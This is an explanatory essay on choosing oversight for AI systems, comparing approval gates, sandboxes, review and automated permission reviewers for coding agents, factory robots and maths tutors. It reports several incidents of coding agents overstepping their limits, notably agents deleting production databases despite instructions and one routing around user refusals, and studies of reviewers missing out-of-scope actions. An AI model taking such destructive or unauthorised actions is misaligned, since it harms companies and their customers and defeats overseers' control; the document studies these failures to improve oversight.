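# Matching AI oversight methods to the domain in which a system acts

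## What the oversight methods are and what each needs to work

Oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let people, or tools acting for them, notice, prevent, correct or stop what the system does. Oversight has become more pressing as AI systems have moved from answering questions to acting in the world, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, now require human oversight for high-risk uses. The arrangements vary widely, from an engineer reading code before it goes live to an emergency stop button on a factory machine. Whether an arrangement works depends largely on what the system does, how quickly it acts, and whether anyone can undo the result.

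Three deployments show how widely those circumstances differ. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, has access to a company's production (live) database of customer records and could delete it. A humanoid robot moves parts in a marked-off area of a factory floor, called a cell, and could fall onto a worker. An AI maths tutor for pupils aged 13 to 15 can do less visible harm by giving them answers, so that they finish their exercises but learn little.

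Telling an agent not to act without permission does not guarantee that it will wait, and companies have already lost databases because agents didn't. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took one call to the cloud provider and nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the outage as lasting 30 hours. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Nine months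 earlier, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a declared "code and action freeze", according to posts by the user, Jason Lemkin, described in Fortune (2025).

### The five methods and when they act

Testing means running the system or its output against set conditions to see whether it meets requirements. Review means inspecting finished work before anyone accepts or uses it. The two overlap, but a test has a pass mark set in advance, while a reviewer can object to a fault that nobody thought to specify.

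An approval gate is a point where the system must wait for approval before it acts. For software agents, it is usually a permission prompt that covers one action, such as running a command. Approval may come from an overseer, the person whose job is to approve, review, monitor or stop the system. It may also come from an automated reviewer, a separate model or rule set that allows or blocks actions in a person's place. An interruption control, such as an emergency stop, halts the system while it is acting.

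Pedagogical mediation is an oversight method for teaching, in which a teacher, tutor or teaching rule controls what help from the AI system reaches the learner, when and in what form. It covers more of the timeline than the other methods, because a teacher can set the rules before a lesson, step in during it and change them afterwards.

| Moment | Method | Coding agent | Factory robot | Maths tutor |
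|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Testing | Engineers run the agent on a copy of the database | Engineers try the robot in an empty cell | Staff feed the tutor typical wrong answers and read its replies |
| Before an action | Approval gate, pedagogical mediation | A delete command waits for a yes | The robot waits for a yes before entering a shared aisle | A rule holds back the worked solution until the pupil has tried |
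| During an action | Interruption control, pedagogical mediation | An engineer halts the session | A worker presses the emergency stop | The teacher pauses the tutor and explains in person |
| After an action | Review, pedagogical mediation | An engineer reads the finished code | An inspector checks the assembled parts | The teacher reads transcripts and adjusts the next lesson |

When the coding agent writes code, there is time for review and further testing before customers are affected, because the code sits in a file until someone puts it into service. There is no such delay when the agent acts directly on a live database. A robot's movements also take effect immediately, so an inspector can check the part the arm put down but cannot check the movement before it happens. The tutor's explanations likewise reach the pupil at once, so a teacher who reads the transcript that evening can only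 improve the next lesson.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control works before or during operation, through technical limits or people in the operating process, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight works through management and policy, or through review of what the system has already done. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives somebody a reason to avoid the next one. Test reports, for example, don't prevent failures by themselves. The paper calls control and oversight together "supervision", which is roughly what "oversight" means to most people and in most laws.

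Under this scheme, approval gates and interruption controls are control, while testing and review are mostly oversight. Pedagogical mediation is both, because it includes a rule that withholds worked solutions (control) and a reading of the transcripts afterward (oversight).

Manheim and Homewood claim that all preventive oversight needs a control to carry it out. Their example is anomaly detection, in which software flags odd behaviour and alerts a person, who must then have some means of stepping in. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release, finds weaknesses that someone still has to fix or guard against. For the coding agent, a failing test protects customers only if some rule stops the failing code from going into service.

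Oversight that repairs harm afterwards can work without such a control, but only if people can reverse the harm without unacceptable loss. A bank that misses a fraudulent payment can often recover the money the next day. A company can restore a deleted database if it keeps backups where the agent cannot reach them, which PocketOS evidently did not do. Nobody can undo an injury such as a crushed hand. The tutor's case is less clear, since a teacher can reteach fractions but cannot recover the time the class lost in the autumn term.

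For teams with no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose reviewers look at 90 per cent of an agent's changes, spot 80 per cent of the harmful ones they see, and can reverse half of those in time. The product, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, is 36 per cent. Perfect detection would raise it only to 45 per cent, so the team would do better to spend its money on backups or a gate.

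Oversight and control are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. An overseer who watches live and steps in is using oversight to trigger a control, and Manheim and Homewood accept that the boundary blurs when the person's involvement varies. They also describe a production line with a human quality check at the end, which can be called either an automated line with separate oversight or a single system with a built-in control. They leave that choice to management, provided it documents the method and its purpose. The label probably matters less than a clear account of the mechanism that responds when someone finds a problem.

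### What an overseer needs

Adding a person does not ensure effective oversight either. Manheim and Homewood describe jobs in which someone approves a decision that the computer has in effect already made, which gives the process only "a veneer of human oversight". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for an overseer to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. It defines an overseer as effective if and only if all four hold.

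Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what results from it. Someone who can only observe lacks this power, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does not work. They write that the power needed varies by system. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applicants, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendation.

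If the coding agent deletes records one by one over several minutes, an engineer who is watching can halt it and save the rest. If it sends one delete call to a cloud provider, as at PocketOS, halting the agent a second later may not stop the deletion, which is now running on the provider's machines. Requiring approval before the call would let the engineer prevent the deletion, and a provider that held deletions for a day would leave time to cancel it.

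Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. A teacher who can switch an AI maths tutor to hints only has the power to intervene, but may see only a dashboard of correct answers. A pupil who worked through the problems and one who coaxed each answer out of the tutor could both score nine out of ten. The teacher needs to see what the pupil tried before getting help and how much the tutor gave away, and needs enough mathematics to recognise a bad explanation. With a full class, nobody can read every session. Sterz and colleagues suggest preselection for such cases, which here could mean filtering for sessions where the tutor gave the solution before the pupil attempted the problem.

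Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it, which requires a person who is awake and paying attention. They give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A supervisor who watches a robot cell through quiet night shifts has the same problem, and more willpower would not help much because the fault is in the design of the job. A person can act quickly and still have self-control. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who slams the stop button by reflex as self-controlled, though they concede in a footnote that one could read the case differently.

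An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. Ill will is rare. Role conflicts are more common, and Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must hire the best candidates and also guard against unfair selection. Similarly, the developer who answers a coding agent's permission prompts often has a deadline to meet. Every refusal slows that developer down, while a wrong approval mostly harms customers. This is a reason to have someone else approve destructive commands. Making overseers answerable for their decisions may help, but it can also backfire. People who have to file a report each time they override a system may let a bad output pass.

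On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible. An engineer who approved a command with no way of knowing what it would do was therefore not morally responsible for the outcome, and blaming the engineer does not make the next command any safer.

The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. They also describe the research on whether people catch machines' errors as mixed. The conditions apply to people, but an automated reviewer still needs the power to block an action and the information to judge it. A rule set has no intentions, so the intentions that matter are those of whoever wrote the rules. It is less clear whose intentions matter when the reviewer is a language model.

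### Where the ideas came from

Engineers met these problems long before there were coding agents. In the 1960s, people who wanted to operate a mechanical arm on the Moon from Earth faced a delay of about 2.6 seconds between sending a command and seeing its result. Operators coped by making a small move, waiting, and making another. The solution, called supervisory control, was to put a computer alongside the arm that could pursue a short-range goal by itself, while a person set goals, watched the results and took over when necessary. A developer who gives a coding agent a one-sentence task and comes back an hour later is practising a version of supervisory control.

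Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how the operator's role in controlling remote undersea vehicles changes with the degree of automation. Their report introduced the idea of levels of automation, a scale from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed this idea into a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. Manheim and Homewood side with later critics of such scales. A level shows who decides and who acts, but not whether the person understands the situation. For example, a coding agent that asks permission for every command ranks low on autonomy even if the developer understands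 none of the commands.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation affects the people left in charge of process plants and flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary running because something has already gone wrong, but the operator no longer gets to practise during ordinary running. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to acquire one, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

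Monitoring is no easier. Attention to an uneventful display fades, and if the computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge reached these conclusions by argument and from other people's studies of industrial operators, so they may apply better to some other domains than to others. For example, a teacher who still gives lessons every day stays in practice, unlike a plant operator behind a screen.

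Bainbridge advises that checks against human error should usually apply to the effects of actions, because a check on the steps assumes that the designer knows how the operator will proceed. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent, so a gate on data loss will catch deletions that a list of forbidden commands misses.

Much also depends on whether stopping a system leaves it in a safe state, meaning that it does no harm if people leave it as it is. The maths tutor reaches a safe state as soon as someone switches it off. A coding agent that stops halfway through a database change may not, and a humanoid robot that loses power in mid-step falls over. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would have the machine do it automatically. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, need stabilising instead. When failure comes within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic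 response will work. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thinks nobody should build the process.

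## Describing a deployment before choosing its oversight

Choosing oversight starts with describing each kind of action the system can take. A coding agent may read a harmless file and delete a customer table within the same minute, so it is little use asking whether the agent as a whole needs approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sorts the actions of AI security tools in this way. A tool may attack an isolated copy of a system on its own, within preset limits, but needs a person's approval to attack the live one.

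The description has to cover every action the system's access allows, including those its owner never intended. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work when it deleted the company's database using an access token it had found in an unrelated file, according to the founder's account in Ticong (2026), *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*. A description of only the assigned task would not have included that deletion.

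For each kind of action, there are seven questions to answer:

- Can anyone undo it?
- How fast does harm follow?
- Can an overseer see the error at the point of review?
- Is it safe to stop the system partway through?
- How many such decisions does the system make per hour?
- Does the harm come at once or build up slowly?
- Who bears it?

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it limits the damage from an error. A developer who finds a bad edit in a code repository can restore the previous version and lose only ten minutes. Undoing an action also means undoing its consequences, which is harder. If a company restores last night's backup, it recovers its customer records but loses today's bookings, and it cannot recall emails the system has already sent.

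### The timing condition

A person can prevent harm only by noticing the error, deciding what to do and acting before the harm occurs:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm**

Time to notice runs from the start of the faulty action, so it includes any wait for the first visible sign. Time to act includes the delay before the system responds. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the gap between a warning sign and the failure limits what an overseer can do in time. If the warning comes too late, even an alert and well-trained person may be unable to prevent the failure.

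Suppose an engineer watching a coding agent needs 5 seconds to notice a wrong command, 10 to decide what to do and 3 to halt the session. The total of 18 seconds is twice as long as the PocketOS deletion took. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported a slower case, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the files were deleted at a steady rate, the same engineer would have lost about 8,600 and saved the other 39,000. An engineer who glanced at the screen only every five minutes would have had about a one-in-three chance of looking during the deletion.

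A robot can leave even less time to intervene. If it topples onto a worker within a second, a colleague who needs two seconds to reach the emergency stop cannot help. The protection has to be automatic, or it has to keep people out of the robot's reach.

The main concern with the maths tutor is that pupils will come to rely on it for answers, which takes weeks. A teacher who notices after a fortnight still has most of the term to correct the problem. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses combined data from days or weeks to change how the system works. The tutor mostly needs systemic oversight, though a teacher may still have to correct a wrong explanation on the spot.

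An approval gate relaxes the timing condition because the action cannot begin until someone approves it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this to an agent that might be scheming, or secretly working against its developers. If the agent's code must pass review before it reaches any important system, a slow reviewer delays the release but does not let the harm through. For problems discovered after the code has gone in, the paper adds a quarantine, in which engineers trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, remove those contributions from every build and check them again.

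Sometimes, however, waiting is harmful. A security system that finds a computer leaking data cannot leave it connected for an hour while somebody reads the request to disconnect it. Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If too little time is available, people cannot approve each action. An accountable person can instead approve an "action envelope" in advance, which is a class of actions with limits on them. The system then acts at its own speed within those limits. People can veto its actions or halt it, and they audit a sample of the actions afterwards.

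### What an overseer can see at the point of review

Reviewers can only catch errors they can see, however much time they have. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a survey of agents in digital, social, virtual and physical environments, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later step. An argument is a value given to a command, such as the name of a database.

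Suppose the coding agent proposes to remove old test accounts, and an engineer agrees. Three steps later, the agent issues a delete command that names the production database instead of the test copy. The plan was sensible, and when the engineer approved it, the error did not yet exist, or at least was not visible.

If the engineer sees every command instead, one dangerous command is easy to miss among hundreds. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Relying on the plan saves time, but it fails in the case of the misnamed database.

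A plan and its individual steps need separate checks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan before the work starts and asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. For a deletion, the prompt should give the actual target and the number of records, because "Clean up test accounts?" doesn't give the person enough information to decide. The prompt also has to come before the deletion. Zhu and Cai class a request that arrives after an irreversible act as notification, because the person can no longer control anything.

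With the tutor, each worked solution may look fine on its own, and overreliance shows only when a teacher compares sessions.

### Controls for different environments

Zhu and Cai also match controls to the environment in which an agent acts. They present these controls as something to evaluate and do not claim that current systems fully implement them.

| Environment | Main controls | Question that remains |
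|---|---|---|
| Software tools in a sandbox (a sealed-off test area) | Commands with fixed formats, lists of permitted actions, commands that are safe to repeat, automatic checks of the result | Did a valid command do what the user wanted? |
| Live websites and computers | Isolated browser, limited credentials, confirmations, checks of transactions against records | Did anyone miss an effect on an account or another person? |
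| Work passed to other agents or people | Identity checks, a limited brief and budget, records of origin, a way to settle disputes | Is the finished work honest, lawful and open to independent checking? |
| Simulated worlds | Evaluators' access to the hidden state, tests under changed conditions, checks that results carry over | Did the agent learn the task or exploit the simulator? |
| Robots and laboratories | Interlocks (devices that block unsafe operation), correct units and known measurement error, staged trials, emergency stop, expert accountability | Is the damage limited if the model or an instrument is wrong? |

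Oversight relies more on physical controls when a system's actions have physical consequences. In software, version control shows what an agent changed, tests check part of the intended behaviour, and developers can often reverse a failed change. Zhu and Cai note that physical actions have no general equivalent of restoring an earlier snapshot. Their robot controls are therefore meant to keep failures small, and they want emergency stops to work even if the model or the network fails.

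An environment's name is only a starting point, though. A coding agent belongs in the first row while it works on a copy and in the second as soon as it obtains a production password. The table also has no row for teaching. An AI tutor may run in secure software, issue only valid commands and keep its records in order, yet still leave pupils unable to solve an equation. Zhu and Cai's survey reviews the literature selectively, so its table is better evidence of which controls experts consider relevant than of how well any of them works.

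Zhu and Cai separate the person who delegates a task from the people it affects. A company may choose a coding agent that deletes its customers' records, and a factory manager may buy a robot that someone else has to work beside. Neither the customers nor the workers can approve or block the system's actions, so they need notice of what it does, a way to challenge it and an institution that is accountable for the result. Pupils with an AI tutor are in a similar position, with the added difficulty that a 13-year-old may like the tutor best when it gives away the answer.

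### What an approval gate is worth

Even when a gate can work, it costs money and attention. Suppose a system takes N actions a week, a share p of them harmful, and each harmful action causes a loss L. Without a gate, the expected weekly loss is N × p × L. A gate with catch rate q, the share of harmful actions it blocks, reduces that to N × p × (1 − q) × L. It also adds a review cost c for every action, including the harmless ones. The value of the gate is the loss it prevents minus the cost of the reviews:

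**value = N × p × q × L − N × c**

The gate is worth using if p × q × L is greater than c. The number of actions doesn't affect this comparison, but it does determine how many reviewers the company needs.

A similar rule for factory inspection dates from 1986, when the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed inspecting every incoming part if the fraction defective exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one (described on Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). His rule is the same condition, but assumes that inspection catches every bad part. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for imperfect reviewers. Its rule is that review is worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeds the chance that remains after review plus the ratio of the review cost to the loss. Substituting p × (1 − q) for the remaining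 chance gives the condition above.

The figures below are illustrative, based on an assumed developer cost of £60 an hour and checking times of 30 seconds for a routine command and five minutes for a destructive one.

| | Routine commands | Destructive commands |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per week | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss per harmful action | £500 | £50,000 |
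| Catch rate | 80% | 80% |
| Loss prevented per week | £40 | £8,000 |
| Cost of review per week | £500 | £100 |
| Value of the gate | −£460 | £7,900 |

The gate on routine commands would lose money even with a perfect reviewer, who would prevent only £50 of loss for £500 of work. The gate on destructive commands would be worth its cost even if the reviewer caught only one harmful command in 50. A team that put both groups behind one gate would see a combined gain of £7,440 a week and might never notice that most of the reviewing was wasted. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because catch rates can fall when people face many prompts.

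Sorting the commands first avoids this. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The gate blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The sorting has to be accurate, since a deletion wrongly labelled routine never reaches the reviewer.

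Results can depend heavily on the assumed catch rate when the margin is thinner. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on business agents, tests policies that decide which cases an agent handles and which go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 per cent raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3 per cent. At 80 per cent, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person.

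The formula also treats each error as separate, but one mistake can lead to others. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a purchasing agent that misreads a supplier's page and places 40 orders before anyone looks. In their model, if errors don't spread, a company should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, review can be worthwhile even when the expected harm per action is below that cost. In one of their examples, the harm is 80 per cent of the review cost, and the cheapest policy is to review about 92 per cent of actions. They acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters in a real deployment. The model also assumes that review removes all the harm, so it probably overstates the benefit of review.

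Easily overlooked downsides of review include delay and the correct actions that reviewers sometimes block or change, which Lonkar counts as a separate outcome. The share of harmful actions can also jump if outsiders can plant instructions in the web pages or messages that an agent reads, so a rate measured in a quiet month is a poor guide to the rate during an attack.

The result depends on whose losses the company counts. If customers bore 99 per cent of the £50,000 and the company ignored their share, the gate on destructive commands would appear to lose £20 a week. The formula suits injuries even less well, because it would justify leaving a worker unprotected if review were expensive enough. For injuries, it makes more sense to set a limit on acceptable risk first and use the formula only to compare arrangements that meet it.

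### The three deployments compared

The table applies the questions to the coding agent, the factory robot and the maths tutor. The hourly figures are rough illustrations, and "rules out" means a method cannot be the main protection.

| Question | Coding agent with a production database | Humanoid robot in a factory cell | Maths tutor for pupils aged 13 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the action? | Code changes, usually. Deletions, only with backups beyond the agent's reach | A misplaced part, yes. An injury, no | A wrong explanation, usually. Lost weeks of learning, only in part |
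| How fast does harm follow? | Seconds for a live command, days for code awaiting release | Often within a second | Minutes for a wrong explanation, weeks for dependence on answers |
| Can an overseer see the error? | Yes, if the prompt shows the exact target. Not from the plan alone | Often only once the movement has begun | Often only across several sessions |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually between commands, but perhaps not during a database change | Not always, as the robot may fall | Yes |
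| How many decisions per hour? | Dozens or hundreds of commands, few of them destructive | Thousands of movement adjustments, a few entries into shared space | Hundreds of replies across a class |
| Is the harm immediate or slow? | Immediate for deletions, sometimes slow for bad code | Immediate | Mostly slow |
| Who bears it? | The company and its customers | Workers near the robot | Pupils |
| **Favours** | Approval gates for destructive commands, testing and review for code | Testing before release, automatic interruption controls, an approval gate for entering shared space | Pedagogical mediation, testing of typical replies, review of transcripts |
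| **Rules out** | A person watching for one-call deletions, approval of every command | Approval of every movement, review after an injury, a power cut as the only stop | Approval of every reply, an emergency stop as the answer to slow harm |

The number of decisions can rule out an oversight method before anyone works out its value. If 30 pupils each receive 20 replies in a lesson and a teacher needs 15 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take two and a half hours. The teacher couldn't plausibly read fast enough to fit them into a one-hour lesson. A rule that withholds solutions until a pupil has made an attempt can cover all 600 replies, and the teacher can spend the lesson with pupils who are stuck.

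### When the answers conflict

The answers will sometimes favour different methods for the same action. It is reasonable to consider irreversible harm first, then timing, then what the overseer can see, and to compare costs only among the methods that remain, since an inexpensive check is useless if it comes too late. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends placing human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, since people cannot approve every step of a long task.

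The robot is the hardest case because its worst harm is irreversible and happens too quickly for anyone to approve the action first. Ghanem argues that a machine should not be able to take actions that fall outside an approved envelope and cannot wait for approval. Ghanem describes envelopes as meant for reversible actions, but the framework's detailed rules also allow fast action where a strong independent check exists. For a robot, that check might be a separate sensor that slows it when someone approaches. If nobody can show that the sensor works, the factory should keep people out of the cell or give the task to a different machine.

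A coding agent may need to make so many deletions that approving each one becomes impractical. It is often easier to change how deletion works than to find more reviewers. If the database holds deleted records for a week before erasing them, an engineer can review the deletions in a daily batch and undo most mistakes. The final erasure still needs approval beforehand. Where waiting for approval would hold up a long job, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes stopping only the steps that depend on the held action.

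Stopping a system quickly can also conflict with stopping it safely. An engineer who sees a faulty database change running wants to halt it at once, but a half-finished change may leave the records unusable. It is best to resolve this before the job starts, by splitting it into stages that each end in a safe state and requiring approval before the first stage. The engineer can then stop at the end of the current stage and lose only that stage's work.

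For the tutor, the conflict is mainly over the teacher's time. Live monitoring might catch a wrong explanation, while reading transcripts is more likely to reveal a pupil who has stopped trying. Testing the tutor on common mistakes before term can prevent some wrong explanations without using lesson time. The teacher can then give priority to the transcripts, because a pupil can usually recover from one bad explanation the following week but may not have time before the exam to make up for a term of copied answers.

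## Approving a coding agent's actions

Requiring approval for a coding agent's commands works only if the reviewer can tell harmful commands from harmless ones. The five common arrangements are a prompt for each action, standing rules that allow some actions in advance, a sandbox, approval of a plan, and an automated reviewer. Most products combine several. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems in April 2026. Of these, 15 asked people to approve actions as they came up, 16 let users set boundaries, and 14 let them write rules. None left the safety decision to a language model alone.

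In August, Anthropic began turning on an automated reviewer, called auto mode, by default in new sessions of its coding agent on most individual and team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### A prompt for each action

A permission prompt normally shows the text of a command, but the same text can have different effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes "make clean && make", which runs instructions stored in a file called a Makefile. The user sees the same prompt whether the project's Makefile says to delete temporary files or to delete the source code and its history.

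*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. User approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let every action through automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the command. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent of the harm was permanent. People publish reports when something goes wrong, so the collection is better evidence of how agents cause damage than of how often they do.

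A command can also look harmless because the harm built up over earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Earlier in the job, the agent copied raw invoice rows into a file, and now it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

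Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Volunteers with an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action approved 43 per cent, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps lowered this to about a third. A fourth version combined the same facts into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and volunteers who saw it approved 24 per cent. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Volunteers also took longer to answer the better prompts, with a median of 33 seconds per decision for the fourth version and 16 for the ordinary one.

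Many developers don't read even ordinary permission prompts closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These figures are self-reported, and respondents probably overstate how carefully they review requests.

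### Standing allow rules

Someone who writes an allow rule approves a category of commands before seeing them. Such rules reduce approval prompts but are easy to make too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly the same as allowing every command, because an agent can write any program and run it in Python.

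Rules that forbid commands have the opposite weakness. A rule against the delete command "rm" does not stop a Python script that deletes the same files. In 52 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect.

Users often write rules to stop a particular annoyance. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and it later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Some products offer a "don't ask again" button on the prompt, so one approval of a small edit can cover every later edit of that type. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people also click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry.

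### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and within those limits every command runs without anyone judging it. This is the most dependable protection for a production database, provided the limits are set in the right place. A sandbox without the access token that the PocketOS agent used, or without a network route to the cloud provider, would have prevented that deletion whatever the agent decided to do. Wang and colleagues attribute the Replit deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production resources during development work.

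A sandbox's boundary is difficult to draw well. Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that blocked test suites and project builds but still let agents delete project files or leak passwords stored inside. When a command fails in a sandbox, many products offer to rerun it outside, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

A less restrictive alternative is to let the agent work freely but hold back its changes until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this by storing every change separately. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. This works for files on the user's own machine, but it cannot undo what the agent has already sent elsewhere, such as a password or a delete request to a cloud provider.

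### Approval of a plan

Claude Code and some other agents can present a plan and wait for the user to accept it before starting. The plan describes the approach in ordinary language but doesn't show the exact commands or the contents of the scripts they run, so the user in the earlier example would miss the misnamed database.

One advantage of plans over prompts is that rejecting a plan can rule out a whole approach. If a user refuses a single command, the agent normally looks for another way to do the job. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user whose agent stopped asking after several refusals and carried on another way. The user could not tell whether the new approach respected those refusals. Salerno and colleagues want products to let users specify whether they are refusing one action or every action that would achieve the same end.

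### Automated reviewers

Anthropic built its automated reviewer partly because of its own incidents, which included an agent that attempted changes to a production database. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each action goes through up to three stages:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project, which version control can undo.
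2. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to a language model that gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning at length.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product prompts a person for a decision.

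The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This stops the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve a command, and it keeps out hostile instructions hidden in web pages. But if an agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer cannot check whose job it is.

Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewer, which wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 per cent of real cases in which an agent had gone too far, but this rate is a rough estimate because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not authorise overwriting a shared history.

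Vague requests make it much harder to approve a coding agent's actions correctly. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, and found that auto mode let through most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November on three products. The reviewer approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93 per cent in Codex and 80 per cent in Qwen Code. In 132 of the 143 cases, the agent had broken a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. For example, the user might have known that the agent was allowed to touch only the user's own files, but nobody had told the reviewer, and using stronger models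 did not solve the problem.

Stating the scope did help. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request, such as one that allowed deleting only development-environment files belonging to a named person and component. Miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8 and 26 per cent, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but a hurried developer will leave gaps.

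An automated reviewer that reads only text has the same trouble with the Makefile as a person does. Wu and colleagues address this by running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, recording what changes, and giving the reviewer that record before the changes become permanent. They tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. In Claude Code, replacing the built-in reviewer with one that received this record cut the share of tasks ending in harm from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent, with the same underlying models.

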